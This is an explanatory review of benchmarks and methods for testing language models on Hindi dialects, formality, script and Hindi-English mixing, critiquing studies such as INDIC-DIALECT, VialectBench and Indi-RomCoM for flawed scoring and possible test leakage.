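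Vaani has 31,255 hours of speech in 105 languages, but transcripts for only 2,043 hours. For one experiment, Pulikodan and colleagues had about 594 transcribed hours in Hindi and 24 in Bhojpuri. They trained a separate speech-recognition model on Hindi from each of nine states, and found that each model did better on speech from nearby states than from distant ones. The recordings are picture descriptions, so they can't directly test whether a model can answer questions. Developers of a written test could still recruit and document contributors in the same way.

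Most of these dialects have no single accepted spelling. Even for Hindi, the Vaani benchmark by Pulikodan and colleagues has three sets of transcripts, any two of which differ in 10 to 13% of words, and dialect transcripts would probably differ more. Sharma and colleagues asked their translators to spell consistently, but the resulting spellings may not match what a Kulluvi speaker types on a phone. A test could present each question in two or three common spellings, and accept several spellings when the model writes in the dialect.

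### Translating, converting or collecting

Translating standard sentences into the dialect gives matched pairs, so differences in question difficulty can't explain a gap between the standard and dialect scores. However, the translation keeps the original's subject, such as cosmic rays in INDIC-DIALECT, and often its phrasing. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that translated sentences may miss natural dialect speech, in which people often switch between languages.

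Converting sentences by rule is cheaper. A program that replaces *mujhe* with *hamke* and *lagtā hai* with *lāgelā* produces the correct Bhojpuri sentence about mangoes. But in *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) used the rule-based program Multi-VALUE to rewrite standard English as Australian, Indian and Northern British English, and they warn that it can introduce stereotyped or overgeneralised patterns. One of the models they trained on the results wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Some Indian English speakers use that verb form, but a model that used it at every opportunity would caricature them. Rule-based conversion is safer when a native speaker corrects the output.

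Collecting natural speech or writing gives the most realistic material but no standard version for comparison. A team could get both by collecting questions in Bhojpuri first and then having speakers translate them into standard Hindi. Some raw material exists in the recordings that Sood and colleagues used, which include two to three hours of unscripted talk per dialect from Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Braj and Magahi speakers answering 39 questions about birth, marriage and death.

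### Four abilities

"Handles Bhojpuri" can mean at least four things, and a model may manage some of them without the others.

| Ability | A test using *hamke ām acchā lāgelā* |
|---|---|
| Naming the dialect | Which variety is this? |
| Understanding it | What does this mean in standard Hindi? |
| Doing a task posed in it | Answer a question in Bhojpuri about which fruit the speaker likes |
| Producing it | Write "I like mango" in Bhojpuri |

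A Hindi speaker from Delhi could probably understand a sentence in a related dialect without being able to name the dialect or write in it. For a health or farming service, understanding the dialect and writing in it matter most, while naming it is useful mainly for sending a message to the right system.

In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) point out that open conversation is a poor test of understanding. If someone says "I ate X today", where X is a dialect word, a model can reply "Was it good?" without knowing what X is. They chose translation into English instead because it requires understanding the whole sentence.

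### INDIC-DIALECT

INDIC-DIALECT, from January 2026, tests how well models name, understand and produce dialects. It covers seven dialects that Sharma and colleagues class under Hindi and four of Odia. Two native speakers per dialect translated 1,000 Hindi sentences, and one expert per dialect checked the results. The advertised 13,000 sentence pairs seem to be these 1,000 sentences in 13 varieties (Hindi, Odia and the 11 dialects), so many entries repeat the same meaning.

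To check consistency, two speakers independently translated 5% of the data, and Sharma and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on fixed labels, and they do not explain how they applied it to free translations. Two correct translations can differ, so it's hard to know what the 0.89 means.

**Naming the dialect.** Sharma and colleagues scored this task with F1, which combines precision (how many of the sentences that a model labels Kulluvi really are Kulluvi) with recall (how many of the Kulluvi sentences it finds):

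F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | Trained on the dialects | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 19.6 |
| BART | Yes | 42.9 |
| DistilBERT | Yes | 46.3 |
| mBART-50 | Yes | 72.5 |
| MuRIL | Yes | 76.5 |
| IndicBERT | Yes | 89.8 |

IndicBERT is a small model trained on 24 Indian languages. Sharma and colleagues trained it further on 70% of the dialect data, or about 700 sentences per dialect. The general models were tested on a different task, so IndicBERT's lead is not proof that they have almost no knowledge of these dialects.

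GPT-4o and Gemini had to reply with only the dialect's name, and their prompt did not list the 11 possible answers. A model that answered "Pahari", a common name for the speech of the Himalayan foothills, would get no credit for a Mandyali sentence. IndicBERT could only choose among the 11 labels. Random guessing from that list would score about 9%, so GPT-4o's 4.3 suggests that it often gave names that were not on the list. A fair comparison would include the list in the prompt, along with a few examples of each dialect.

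Some sentences are also impossible to label. For the Meerut sentence that matches standard Hindi, "Hindi" is a reasonable answer, but only "Meerut" is marked correct. The decimals are unreliable too. F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall, yet Gemini's reported F1 of 19.62 exceeds its precision of 19.32 and its recall of 17.82. These problems could not explain the whole gap between 19.6 and 89.8, much of which could come from the training and the list of labels.

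Sharma and colleagues also trained a separate IndicBERT for each state. For the three Uttar Pradesh dialects, F1 rose from 71.7 with the combined model to 83.5 with the state model. They take this as evidence for training by region, but the state model had only three labels instead of 11, which makes the task easier.

The multiple-choice task tests understanding of a dialect by asking for the right translation out of four. The combined IndicBERT reached an F1 of 77.5. The Uttar Pradesh dialects, which were the hardest to identify, were the easiest to understand, with an F1 of 80.8 compared with 73.6 for those of Himachal Pradesh. This makes sense, because dialects closer to Hindi are harder to tell apart and easier to understand.

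Sharma and colleagues did not score GPT-4o or Gemini on this task, so the benchmark's results don't show how well general models understand the dialects. They give only a few examples of wrong translations. In one, ChatGPT translates a Sirmouri question meaning "Do you have pets?" as "Have you ever raised or kept an animal?" This mistranslation still shows considerably more understanding than one would expect from a naming score of 4.3.

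The third task, translation, uses BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Sharma and colleagues compared four methods, all using a version of IndicBERT or a word-for-word dictionary they made from the training data.

| Method | Dialect to standard | Standard to dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary only | 23.4 | 31.7 |
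| Model only | 46.6 | 27.6 |
| Dictionary output, then model | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| Original and dictionary output together, then model | 61.3 | 33.8 |

The model alone did worse than the dictionary at translating into a dialect. The best method for one direction was far from the best for the other, so a system that translates well from a dialect may still translate badly into it.

The results don't include a score for copying the input unchanged, which would be 100 for the Meerut sentence above. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell how much of the 48.4 comes from learning the dialects and how much comes from their overlap with Hindi and Odia.

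At least one printed reference also looks wrong. For a sentence about village children cleaning a pond, the Mandyali reference is identical to the Hindi, while the model's version has dialect forms such as *āsāre* for "our". If the dataset contains the same mistake, the model lost BLEU points for writing Mandyali.

**Were the test answers in the training data?** Sharma and colleagues divided the data 70:30 between training and testing, but do not say whether they kept all versions of a sentence together. Suppose they split the rows at random. A Kulluvi test sentence has six sister versions in the other Hindi dialects, each with a 70% chance of being in the training data with the same Hindi translation. The chance that at least one is there is:

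1 − 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.999

The combined model would then have seen the right Hindi answer to almost every test question about a Hindi dialect.

The evidence on whether this happened is mixed. In one printed example, a Bhatnair sentence about a brother in a maths olympiad uses the plain verb *jītau* ("won"). The model translated it with the longer phrase *jīt hāsil kī* ("achieved victory"), exactly as in the reference. A model that had memorised the Hindi sentence would do this, but the phrase is common enough that the match could be a coincidence. On the multiple-choice task, a model that recognised the right answers should have scored higher than 77.5.

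Until Sharma and colleagues clarify the split, the scores of the trained models are best read as upper estimates. Mizumoto and colleagues had two separate sets of Japanese sentences and easily avoided this problem by testing on one set whenever they trained on dialect versions of the other.

### What exists for Bhojpuri, Awadhi and Magahi

INDIC-DIALECT leaves out the large eastern varieties, but researchers have tested translation for several of them.

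Sood and colleagues started from 369 Hindi sentences that native speakers had translated aloud into Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Braj and Magahi. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and the team refined the transcripts with a language model. After removing duplicates and badly formed sentences, they had 267 sentences available in all four varieties, Hindi and English, and drew their test set from these. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into Hindi with no examples in the prompt.

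| Model | Awadhi | Braj | Magahi | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.7 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.9 | 26.6 | 32.0 | 9.3 |
| Sarvam-1B | 12.1 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 8.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored close to GPT-4o in Bhojpuri but far below it in Magahi, where Llama 3 70B also outscored DeepSeek-V3. Bhojpuri and Magahi belong to the same branch of Indo-Aryan, but a good score in one did not reliably predict a good score in the other. Sarvam-1B, the only model in the table built for Indian languages, scored poorly, but it is also by far the smallest.

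The wording of the prompt mattered as well. When Sood and colleagues told a Llama model that it was a professional translator, it scored 36.5 for Bhojpuri to English, compared with 29.1 when they gave it a plain instruction. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same set of prompts for every model, preferably with more than one prompt in the set.

These results need care because the test is small and a language model that cleans up dialect transcripts may push them towards standard Hindi. The tables also contain errors. All 12 figures for Mistral 24B with example translations in the prompt reappear for Mistral 7B with step-by-step reasoning, but the Awadhi and Bhojpuri columns are swapped. The study's comparison of prompting methods is unreliable until someone corrects the tables.

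FLORES-200 has more sentences and covers all of these varieties except Braj. It contains the same sentences in every language, so an evaluator can have a model translate them into English from both standard Hindi and Bhojpuri, then compare the scores. The main drawback is that the test has been public for years, so recent models may have trained on it.

Both of these tests rely on automatic scores. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year, added Bhojpuri in 2025 with human evaluation. The organisers first planned translation from Bhojpuri into English but then reversed the direction (WMT, 2025), so the test measures how well a system produces Bhojpuri.

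According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the English material consisted of opinion articles, an amateur story, social media threads and transcripts of online videos, with about 9,000 to 10,000 words of each. This material is more varied and less formal than that in the other Bhojpuri tests. NLLB, Meta's older translation model, ranked between eighth and tenth in Bhojpuri, its best rank for any language pair. COILD-BHO, an entry built on Llama 2, ranked between 13th and 15th.

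Kocmi and colleagues left Bhojpuri out of their automatic check of the human reference translations because nobody has established that the scoring tools work for it. In their results for other languages, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but people judged it considerably worse than the best systems. Anyone testing how well a model writes Bhojpuri should therefore budget for human judges.

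The lack of training material is another obstacle. Singh, Kumar and Ekbal had 29,749 sentence pairs, including those they set aside for testing, for the WMT entry described in *Instruction-Tuned English to Bhojpuri Neural Machine Translation Using Contrastive Preference Optimization*. WMT's separate task for low-resource Indian languages grew from four language pairs in 2023 to eleven in 2026, but it does not help because *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) lists only languages of the north-east, such as Khasi and Bodo.

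All of these are translation tests. The most detailed evidence on other tasks posed in a dialect comes from outside India.

### Tasks in Vietnamese and other dialects

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest design. Its benchmark, VialectBench, starts with 400 standard Vietnamese items with known answers. Speakers rewrote each one in six regional varieties, which produced 2,400 dialect items. The four tasks were recognising emotions, judging whether one statement follows from another, finding an answer in a passage, and answering multiple-choice questions.

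In the passage task, the question is in dialect and the passage is in standard Vietnamese. A Bhojpuri speaker faces a similar situation when asking about a government notice in official Hindi. Researchers could copy the design by having speakers rewrite the questions of an existing Hindi reading test in dialect.

Rewriting test items in regional varieties of Vietnamese lowered scores by an average of 2.8 percentage points across ten models, but the effect varied widely by region and task. Northern rewrites, which are closest to the standard, raised scores by 0.4 points, so rewriting an item does not by itself seem to lower scores. The variety spoken from Quang Binh to Hue, in central Vietnam, lowered them by 6.2 points overall and by 9.8 on the passage task. GPT-4o lost only about one point on average, and the other nine models have at most nine billion parameters, so larger and newer models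 may also lose little.

Two features of the test could exaggerate the losses. Tran and colleagues chose items with many dialect-sensitive words, and reviewers rated 6.5% of the rewrites as failing to preserve the meaning. If any of those rewrites remained in the final test, an answer marked wrong might have been a sensible reading of the rewritten sentence.

They also counted harmful flips, items that a model answered correctly in the standard language but wrongly in the dialect. An average score can hide these flips. If a model loses ten correct answers out of 100 and gains eight others, its score falls by only two points, but ten people who would have received a right answer in the standard language receive a wrong one. In the central dialects, 6.5% of items were harmful flips.

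Tran and colleagues describe two other benchmarks. AraDiCE (2025) tests modern standard Arabic and three Arabic dialects on several tasks, with dialect versions that people rewrote or corrected. DialectBench (2024) covers 281 varieties in 40 groups and ten tasks. AraDiCE is the better template for a first Bhojpuri test, because matched items in a few dialects can isolate the effect of the dialect. DialectBench's breadth makes it more useful for finding neglected varieties, though Painter and colleagues note that its task of naming the variety of English has labels for British, American and generic English but none for Indian or Australian English.

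### Producing a dialect

Painter and colleagues give the example of three customers asking about a late parcel. One writes in Indian English ("kindly do the needful"), one in Northern British English ("summat were up wi' the courier") and one in Australian English. A current model understands all three and answers each in standard American English.

To study this gap, the researchers further trained three small open models on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) from 18 varieties of English, then trained versions for each of the three target varieties. For the Llama version, two people per variety compared pairs of answers and chose the more dialectal one. Excluding ties, they chose the dialect-trained model's answer over the ordinary model's in 84% of comparisons for Indian English, 87% for Northern British English and 48% for Australian English, which is no better than chance.

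The last stage of training rewarded the models in one of three ways. The choice of reward changed the style of the answers but had little consistent effect on tests of understanding. In Indian English, for example, the three Llama versions scored between 81.0% and 82.6% on recognising sentiment, but people who were asked which of the three sounded most dialectal gave half their votes to one of them. A benchmark with dialect only in its questions would not have measured this difference.

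Counting dialect features did not work well as a substitute for human judgement. The training method that scored highest on the automatic count was not the one that people found most dialectal. Using the language model Phi-4 as a judge was no more reliable. In one comparison for Australian English, Phi-4 chose the version trained for that variety every time, while people chose that version in only 34% of the judgements that were not ties.

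The exact percentages are uncertain because each variety had only two judges, and agreement between them was modest. English is also far better documented than Bhojpuri or Magahi. Still, INDIC-DIALECT's translation results support the same conclusion. A developer who promises answers in Bhojpuri should test the answers separately from the questions.

### Comparing a dialect score with a standard score

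Suppose two models take the same test in standard Hindi and in a dialect. Mizumoto and colleagues measure how well performance holds up with a robustness ratio:

robustness = dialect score ÷ standard score

A ratio of 1 means that the dialect makes no difference to the score. The ratio is easier to compare between strong and weak models than a drop in points, but it can mislead when random guessing earns a good score. With four answer options, a model that guesses at random scores about 25% in both varieties, so its ratio is about 1.

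In the Vietnamese study, for example, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 33% on judging whether one statement follows from another, both in the standard language and in all six dialects. Guessing among the three possible answers would produce the same score.

The correction follows from a simple model of guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right, its score is:

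S = k + (1 − k)c

so that k = (S − c) ÷ (1 − c). Dividing the k for the dialect by the k for the standard gives:

corrected robustness = (dialect score − c) ÷ (standard score − c)

Here are two models on a test with four options, where c is 25%:

| Model | Standard | Dialect | Plain ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 35 ÷ 55 = 0.64 |
| B | 40% | 32% | 0.80 | 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47 |

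Model B looks more robust by the plain ratio but less robust after the correction, because it had little knowledge to begin with and lost more than half of it in the dialect. Model A also performs better in the dialect, which matters most to a dialect speaker.

The same reversal occurs with real scores. On the Vietnamese task with three answers, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64% to 59% in the Quang Binh–Hue variety, and Mistral 7B fell from 47% to 44%. Mistral has the slightly higher plain ratio (0.94 against 0.92), but Qwen has the higher ratio after correcting for guessing (0.84 against 0.78). The task seems to have only 100 items per variety, so neither difference is firm evidence about the two models.

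Translation scores have a similar problem, because even bad translations get high scores on some measures. Mizumoto and colleagues tested a Llama model on one set of Japanese dialect sentences and scored the same translations with two measures. BLEU fell from 0.274 to 0.230, a ratio of 0.84. BLEURT, which uses a trained model to compare meanings, fell from 0.715 to 0.678, a ratio of 0.95.

The choice of measure can greatly change a robustness ratio. In Sood and colleagues' results for translation from Bhojpuri to Hindi, Mistral 7B scored 1.3 on BLEU and GPT-4o scored 38.3. On BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, they scored 91.7 and 96.2. A ratio based on BERTScore would be close to 1 for almost any model. Robustness ratios are therefore comparable only when they come from the same measure and the same test.

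The corrected ratio is less reliable when models don't guess evenly, for example because they rule out one option or favour the first. It is also unstable when the standard score is close to chance. If model B's dialect score of 32% comes from 100 questions, its standard error is about 4.7 points. Lowering the dialect score by that much gives a corrected ratio of 0.15, and raising it gives 0.78, even if the standard score is exact. For a model like B, it is better to report the two scores and the number of questions without the ratio.

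## Testing formality, script and mixed Hindi–English

A message from Patna can differ from exam Hindi in ways that have little to do with dialect. The writer may address the reader as a close friend, prefer everyday words to official ones, type in Latin letters and use English nouns. If a model answers the message badly, testers can't tell from that message alone which feature was responsible, but they can find out by changing one feature at a time.

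### One request in six versions

The table does this with the request "Help me write the application."

| Change | Text in the test | Pronunciation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version: polite, everyday words | आप अर्ज़ी लिखने में मेरी मदद कीजिए | āp arzī likhne meṁ merī madad kījie |
| Familiar "you" | तुम अर्ज़ी लिखने में मेरी मदद करो | tum arzī likhne meṁ merī madad karo |
| Intimate "you" | तू अर्ज़ी लिखने में मेरी मदद कर | tū arzī likhne meṁ merī madad kar |
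| Sanskrit-derived words | आप आवेदन लिखने में मेरी सहायता कीजिए | āp āvedan likhne meṁ merī sahāytā kījie |
| English words | आप एप्लिकेशन लिखने में मेरी हेल्प कीजिए | āp application likhne meṁ merī help kījie |
| Latin script | aap arzi likhne mein meri madad kijiye | Same as the starting version |

Hindi has three words for "you", and the verb changes with them. *Āp* is polite, *tum* is familiar, and *tū* is either intimate or rude, depending on who says it to whom. The test version that mixes in English words stays in Devanagari, because also switching to Latin letters would change two features at once.

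With 100 requests, this design produces 600 items. Testing every combination of three pronouns, three kinds of vocabulary and two scripts would take 1,800 items, and some would sound odd, such as those pairing *tū* with the official word *sahāytā*. A sensible compromise is to add one combination that people type very often, English words in Latin script.

The right answer should usually be the same in all six versions. An application's due date, for example, doesn't depend on which pronoun the question uses. But the pronoun also indicates something about the relationship between speaker and listener, so a comment that is friendly with *tū* may be cold with *āp*, or the other way round. For tasks that involve tone or offence, test makers need people to judge each version separately.

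### Respect in pronouns and verbs

Hindi also marks respect for the person being spoken about. A writer has to choose between the respectful *ve chikitsak hain* and the plain *vah chikitsak hai* for "She is a doctor". *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice in about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each of Hindi and Bengali, and then in the output of six models.

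GPT-4o labelled the articles, and its labels matched those of native speakers 93% of the time on a sample of 100 Hindi articles. Respectful forms appeared in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones. In Hindi, about 82% of articles on men used them, compared with 68% of those on women. Hindi editors also used them less for children, foreigners and people with bad reputations. For example, the Bengali article on Malala Yousafzai uses respectful forms, while the Hindi one uses plain forms.

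The models had four tasks. They wrote a paragraph about either a named subject or an invented character, and they either wrote it directly in Hindi or Bengali or wrote it in English and then translated it. The table shows how often each model used respectful forms in Hindi.

| Model | Hindi, named | Hindi, invented | Translated, named | Translated, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 80.8% | 56.1% | 60.8% |
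| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 94.7% | 37.9% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 72.9% | 58.7% | 49.9% | 74.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.9% | 23.9% | 28.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.9% | 96.4% | 64.0% | 83.5% |
| Krutrim-2 | 70.6% | 86.5% | 35.1% | 75.0% |

When referring to named people, five of the six models used respectful forms less often in translations from English than in text they wrote directly in Hindi. Five models showed the same pattern in Bengali. English has no such forms, so a translator has to add them based on knowledge of the person, and these models often didn't. Translated benchmarks may therefore contain Hindi that is blunter than what a Hindi writer would produce.

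The comparison between named and invented subjects is harder to interpret, because the prompts for direct writing also differed in other ways. For invented characters, the prompt asked for an entirely imaginary story. Mukherjee and colleagues also swap the two Wikipedia figures at one point in their discussion, so they overstate how far the models fall short in Hindi.

A model could use respectful forms about as often as Wikipedia does and still use them for the wrong people. Wikipedia is also a flawed standard for respectful language, given how it treats women. A better test would describe situations in which nearly all speakers agree on the right form, such as a letter about a teacher, and count the model's wrong choices. The study also covers only the third person, so it leaves out *tū*, *tum* and *āp*.

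Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, tested casual and formal forms of the second person. They started from 100 English social media comments, 85 of which were ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. Team members translated each comment by hand into casual and formal Hindi, changing the pronouns and verb endings. Eight models, four American and four Indian, rated every comment from 0 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. So did 175 disabled people, though only the 45 participants in India could rate the Hindi versions.

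One comment, which tells a disabled person to love themselves because love will cure the pain, has a casual version with *kar* and a formal version with *karein*. Disabled raters found the casual version encouraging and the formal one insensitive, apparently because they imagined a friend saying the first and a stranger saying the second. Llama 3.1 70B's output described the casual version as "very hurtful and dismissive" and the formal one as only "mildly ableist".

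Phutane and Vashistha conclude that people rated casual Hindi as less toxic while models rated it as more harmful. Their own results are more mixed:

| Raters | Toxicity of casual Hindi compared with formal |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B, Krutrim 2 | Higher |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Airavata | Lower |
| GPT-4o, Nanda, Gajendra | No significant difference |
| Disabled people in India | Slightly lower |

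The difference in people's responses to the two versions is weak. Its test statistic, Z = −1.86, corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, although the paper reports it as below 0.001 in one place and below 0.05 in another. People's ableism ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. The study shows that a pronoun can change a model's judgement of harm, and that the direction of the change varies between models. It doesn't establish that all the models are biased against casual Hindi.

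The comparison with English needs similar care. The American models rated the toxicity of "What is wrong with you?" at 8.32 on average in English and 3.17 in Hindi. But the Hindi, *teri pareshaani kya hai* in its casual form, is closer to the kinder question "What is troubling you?" Before treating such a gap as a model failure, a test maker should have someone translate the Hindi back into English without seeing the original.

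### Everyday and official vocabulary

There is much less evidence on vocabulary. Banerjee and Varshney write that current benchmarks almost never measure whether a model copes with changes in register. They propose tests in which a model answers questions about a story told in a colloquial register, or judges whether a literary sentence follows from a spoken one, but their paper includes no scores.

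For Hindi, researchers could have speakers rewrite a government notice in everyday words, then ask the same questions about both versions. The writers would have to avoid adding explanations. If the official version uses a technical term for a land record and the everyday version says what the record is for, the everyday version is easier partly because it gives more information.

### Devanagari or Latin letters

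The best evidence from real users is on script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested models on WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to an Indian maternal health charity. Of the 860 Hindi messages in their sample, 702 (82%) were in Latin letters. A 2014 study of mixed Hindi–English social media, cited in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025), found that 93% of native Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin letters.

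Eight models sorted the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. The sample included five Indian languages, Nepali and English. On average, the five strongest models scored between one and eight points lower on romanised messages than on those in the language's own script. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of script, because people who type in Latin letters may also ask different questions or write more carelessly.

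Khullar and colleagues therefore built a second set from 453 English health prompts, which GPT-4o translated into both scripts. With the same content in each script, romanised text still lowered scores by an average of 5.4 points, and by about three points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap for Hindi was smaller than in the real messages. GPT-4o probably spells romanised Hindi more regularly than people do in messages such as "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye" (what to do and not do in the eighth month). The controlled test may therefore understate how much romanised text lowers scores.

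Romanised text mostly made the four best models more likely to label a message as having too little information. This would annoy users and burden staff but is less dangerous than missing an emergency. Across all the languages, the models gave this label to 25.2% of romanised non-emergencies, compared with 12.8% of those in native script. GPT-4o gave it to the question about the eighth month. The models recognised emergencies almost equally well in both scripts (65.4% of the romanised ones and 66.8% of the others), and they labelled romanised emergencies as non-emergencies less often (15.3% against 21.2%).

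Converting romanised messages to native script first closed most of the gap in scores. When GPT-4o did the conversion, its own score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Both models scored about 78 on messages originally in native script. Evaluators should therefore state whether a score is for a model alone or for a system with a conversion step.

Test makers who convert Devanagari to Latin letters have to choose a spelling. In *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?*, Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues (2026) showed 32 people the same sentences in three forms. The participants liked Devanagari and casual romanisation (*wo naach rahe hain*, "they are dancing") about equally, and rule-based romanisation (*wo naacha rahe hain*) much less. Software that converts letter by letter produces the rule-based spelling, which few people would type.

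Some users will also want the reply in Latin letters. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) gave four models 142 English questions with their answers and asked for romanised versions. In Hindi, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 produced no invalid answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash included non-Latin characters in eight, and Qwen3.5-35B copied the English unchanged in three. A program can catch both faults, but native speakers had to judge whether the remaining answers sounded natural. They preferred GPT-5.5 to Claude, partly for its more suitable register. There was only one rater per language, and together they scored 72 answers across four models and three languages.

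### Indi-RomCoM and the share of English

Indi-RomCoM, from June 2026, is the broadest attempt to vary the amount of mixing. Its seven tasks are word analogies, breaking a question into steps, school maths, recognising paraphrases, sentiment, toxicity and inference (whether one statement follows from another). Das and colleagues produced versions of 700 original items in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, each at three levels of mixing, for a total of 8,400 items.

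1. For the three tasks that existed only in English, Google Translate produced a first version in each language and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved it. The other tasks mostly had published translations.
2. Claude then replaced some of the words in the English text with Indian ones. At the lowest level it replaced only terms central to the task. The middle level added connecting words such as "but" and concrete nouns such as "police", and the highest added small grammatical words and whole phrases.
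3. Software converted the Indian words to Latin letters.

The 25%, 50% and 75% levels refer to the share of English words replaced, so the 75% version should have the most Hindi.

Das and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows accuracy for seven of them when the prompt contained no examples, averaged over the seven tasks and four languages.

| Model | English | 25% | 50% | 75% | Drop from English to 75% |
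|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% | 7.5 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.6% | 50.5% | 4.0 |
| Airavata-7B | 38.6% | 36.4% | 33.6% | 32.9% | 5.7 |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.7% | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% | −4.3 |

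Sarvam-30B, a model trained for Indian languages, lost slightly more than Claude did. Hindi had the highest average accuracy of the four languages, so these figures probably understate Hindi accuracy slightly. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Claude's scores by about six points at every level, including English, but the drop at 75% stayed nearly the same, at 7.0 points.

The mixed versions were harder for most models than the English originals, but these results don't show that mixing was the reason, because the two versions differ in language, script and vocabulary. To separate these effects, the benchmark would need the same items in Devanagari Hindi and in romanised Hindi without added English. Comparing English with Devanagari Hindi would then measure the effect of the language, comparing Devanagari with romanised Hindi would measure the effect of the script, and comparing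 romanised Hindi with the mixed version would measure the effect of the English words.

The levels are also much closer together than their names suggest. Das and colleagues measured the mixing with an index, the share of replaceable English words that Claude had replaced. Names, numbers and formulas don't count as replaceable. These are the averages across the four languages:

| Task | "25%" | "50%" | "75%" |
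|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.004 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Sentiment | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.094 |
| School maths | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.152 |
| Toxicity | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.981 |
| All seven tasks | 0.249 | 0.294 | 0.360 |
| Intended range | 0.15–0.35 | 0.35–0.60 | 0.60–0.85 |

On average, the two higher levels miss their intended ranges. A "75%" sentiment item has less than a tenth of its English replaced with Hindi, while a "25%" toxicity item has most of it replaced. In the printed example of a Hindi maths problem at the 50% level, the problem is entirely in English and only the solution is mixed. Averaging over tasks at the same level therefore combines nearly pure English with nearly pure Hindi.

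Claude lost 5.3 of its 7.5 points at the lowest level, which is puzzling because the average inference item there had fewer than one English word in 200 replaced. The prompt's instructions also changed with the level, which may explain part of the drop. With only 100 base items per task, small differences between levels are unreliable.

Other details suggest errors in the results. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have scores identical to the decimal in every condition, which is hardly possible for three different models. Qwen3-14B scored 29.5% in English, while the far smaller Qwen3.5-2B scored 58.0%. Perhaps the scoring program failed to extract many of Qwen3-14B's answers, which would also explain why that model appeared to do better on mixed text. Until someone corrects or reruns these results, the rows for these models are a poor basis for choosing a model.

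The toxicity task's description also conflicts with its printed Hindi example. According to the description, only the label and explanation that the model had to produce mixed languages, and the harmful text never did. But the input in the example is a mixed insult. If the description is right, low scores on this task are weak evidence of whether models recognise abuse in Hinglish. The insult also switches from *tu* to *tum*, a change in the level of respect that a test of pronouns would have to avoid.

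### Slipping back into English

A model can understand a Hinglish question and still reply in English. Das and colleagues call the share of such replies the register defection rate. By their definition, a reply counts as English if a language detector labels more than 70% of its words as English:

reversion rate = replies with over 70% English words ÷ all replies

The prompts told each model to respond in the language and script of the input. In pilot runs without that instruction, all the models defaulted to English. With it, the average rates varied widely:

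| Model | Replies counted as English |
|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 16.5% |
| Sarvam-30B | 26.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% |

For Claude, the rate rose from 31.4% at the lowest level of mixing to 40.6% at the highest. Das and colleagues conclude that training on Indian languages helps models stay in the mixed register. This conclusion is plausible, but the measure may not support it, because the paper defines the measure in two ways. In the results for models that the team trained further on mixed text, a reply counts as English if more than 70% of it is in basic Latin characters.

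Three of the seven words in the reply "Is loan ke liye income proof chahiye" ("This loan needs proof of income") are English, or 43%. The word rule therefore does not classify it as an English reply, but the character rule does, as it does every other reply in romanised Hindi. The further-trained models had a rate of 99.9% under the character rule, and the paper acknowledges that this reflects the script.

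The untrained Llama models' rates of nearly 100% look suspiciously similar. If the character rule also produced the main results, a model that ignored the instruction and answered in Devanagari would get the best score. Many answers in the sentiment, inference and paraphrase tasks are just a number, which isn't in any language.

The word rule is hard to apply because some romanised Hindi words look like English ones. In the reply about the loan, *is* means "this". One item in the benchmark ends with "General May ke daftar mein the", where *the* means "were". A detector that judges each word alone will count both as English.

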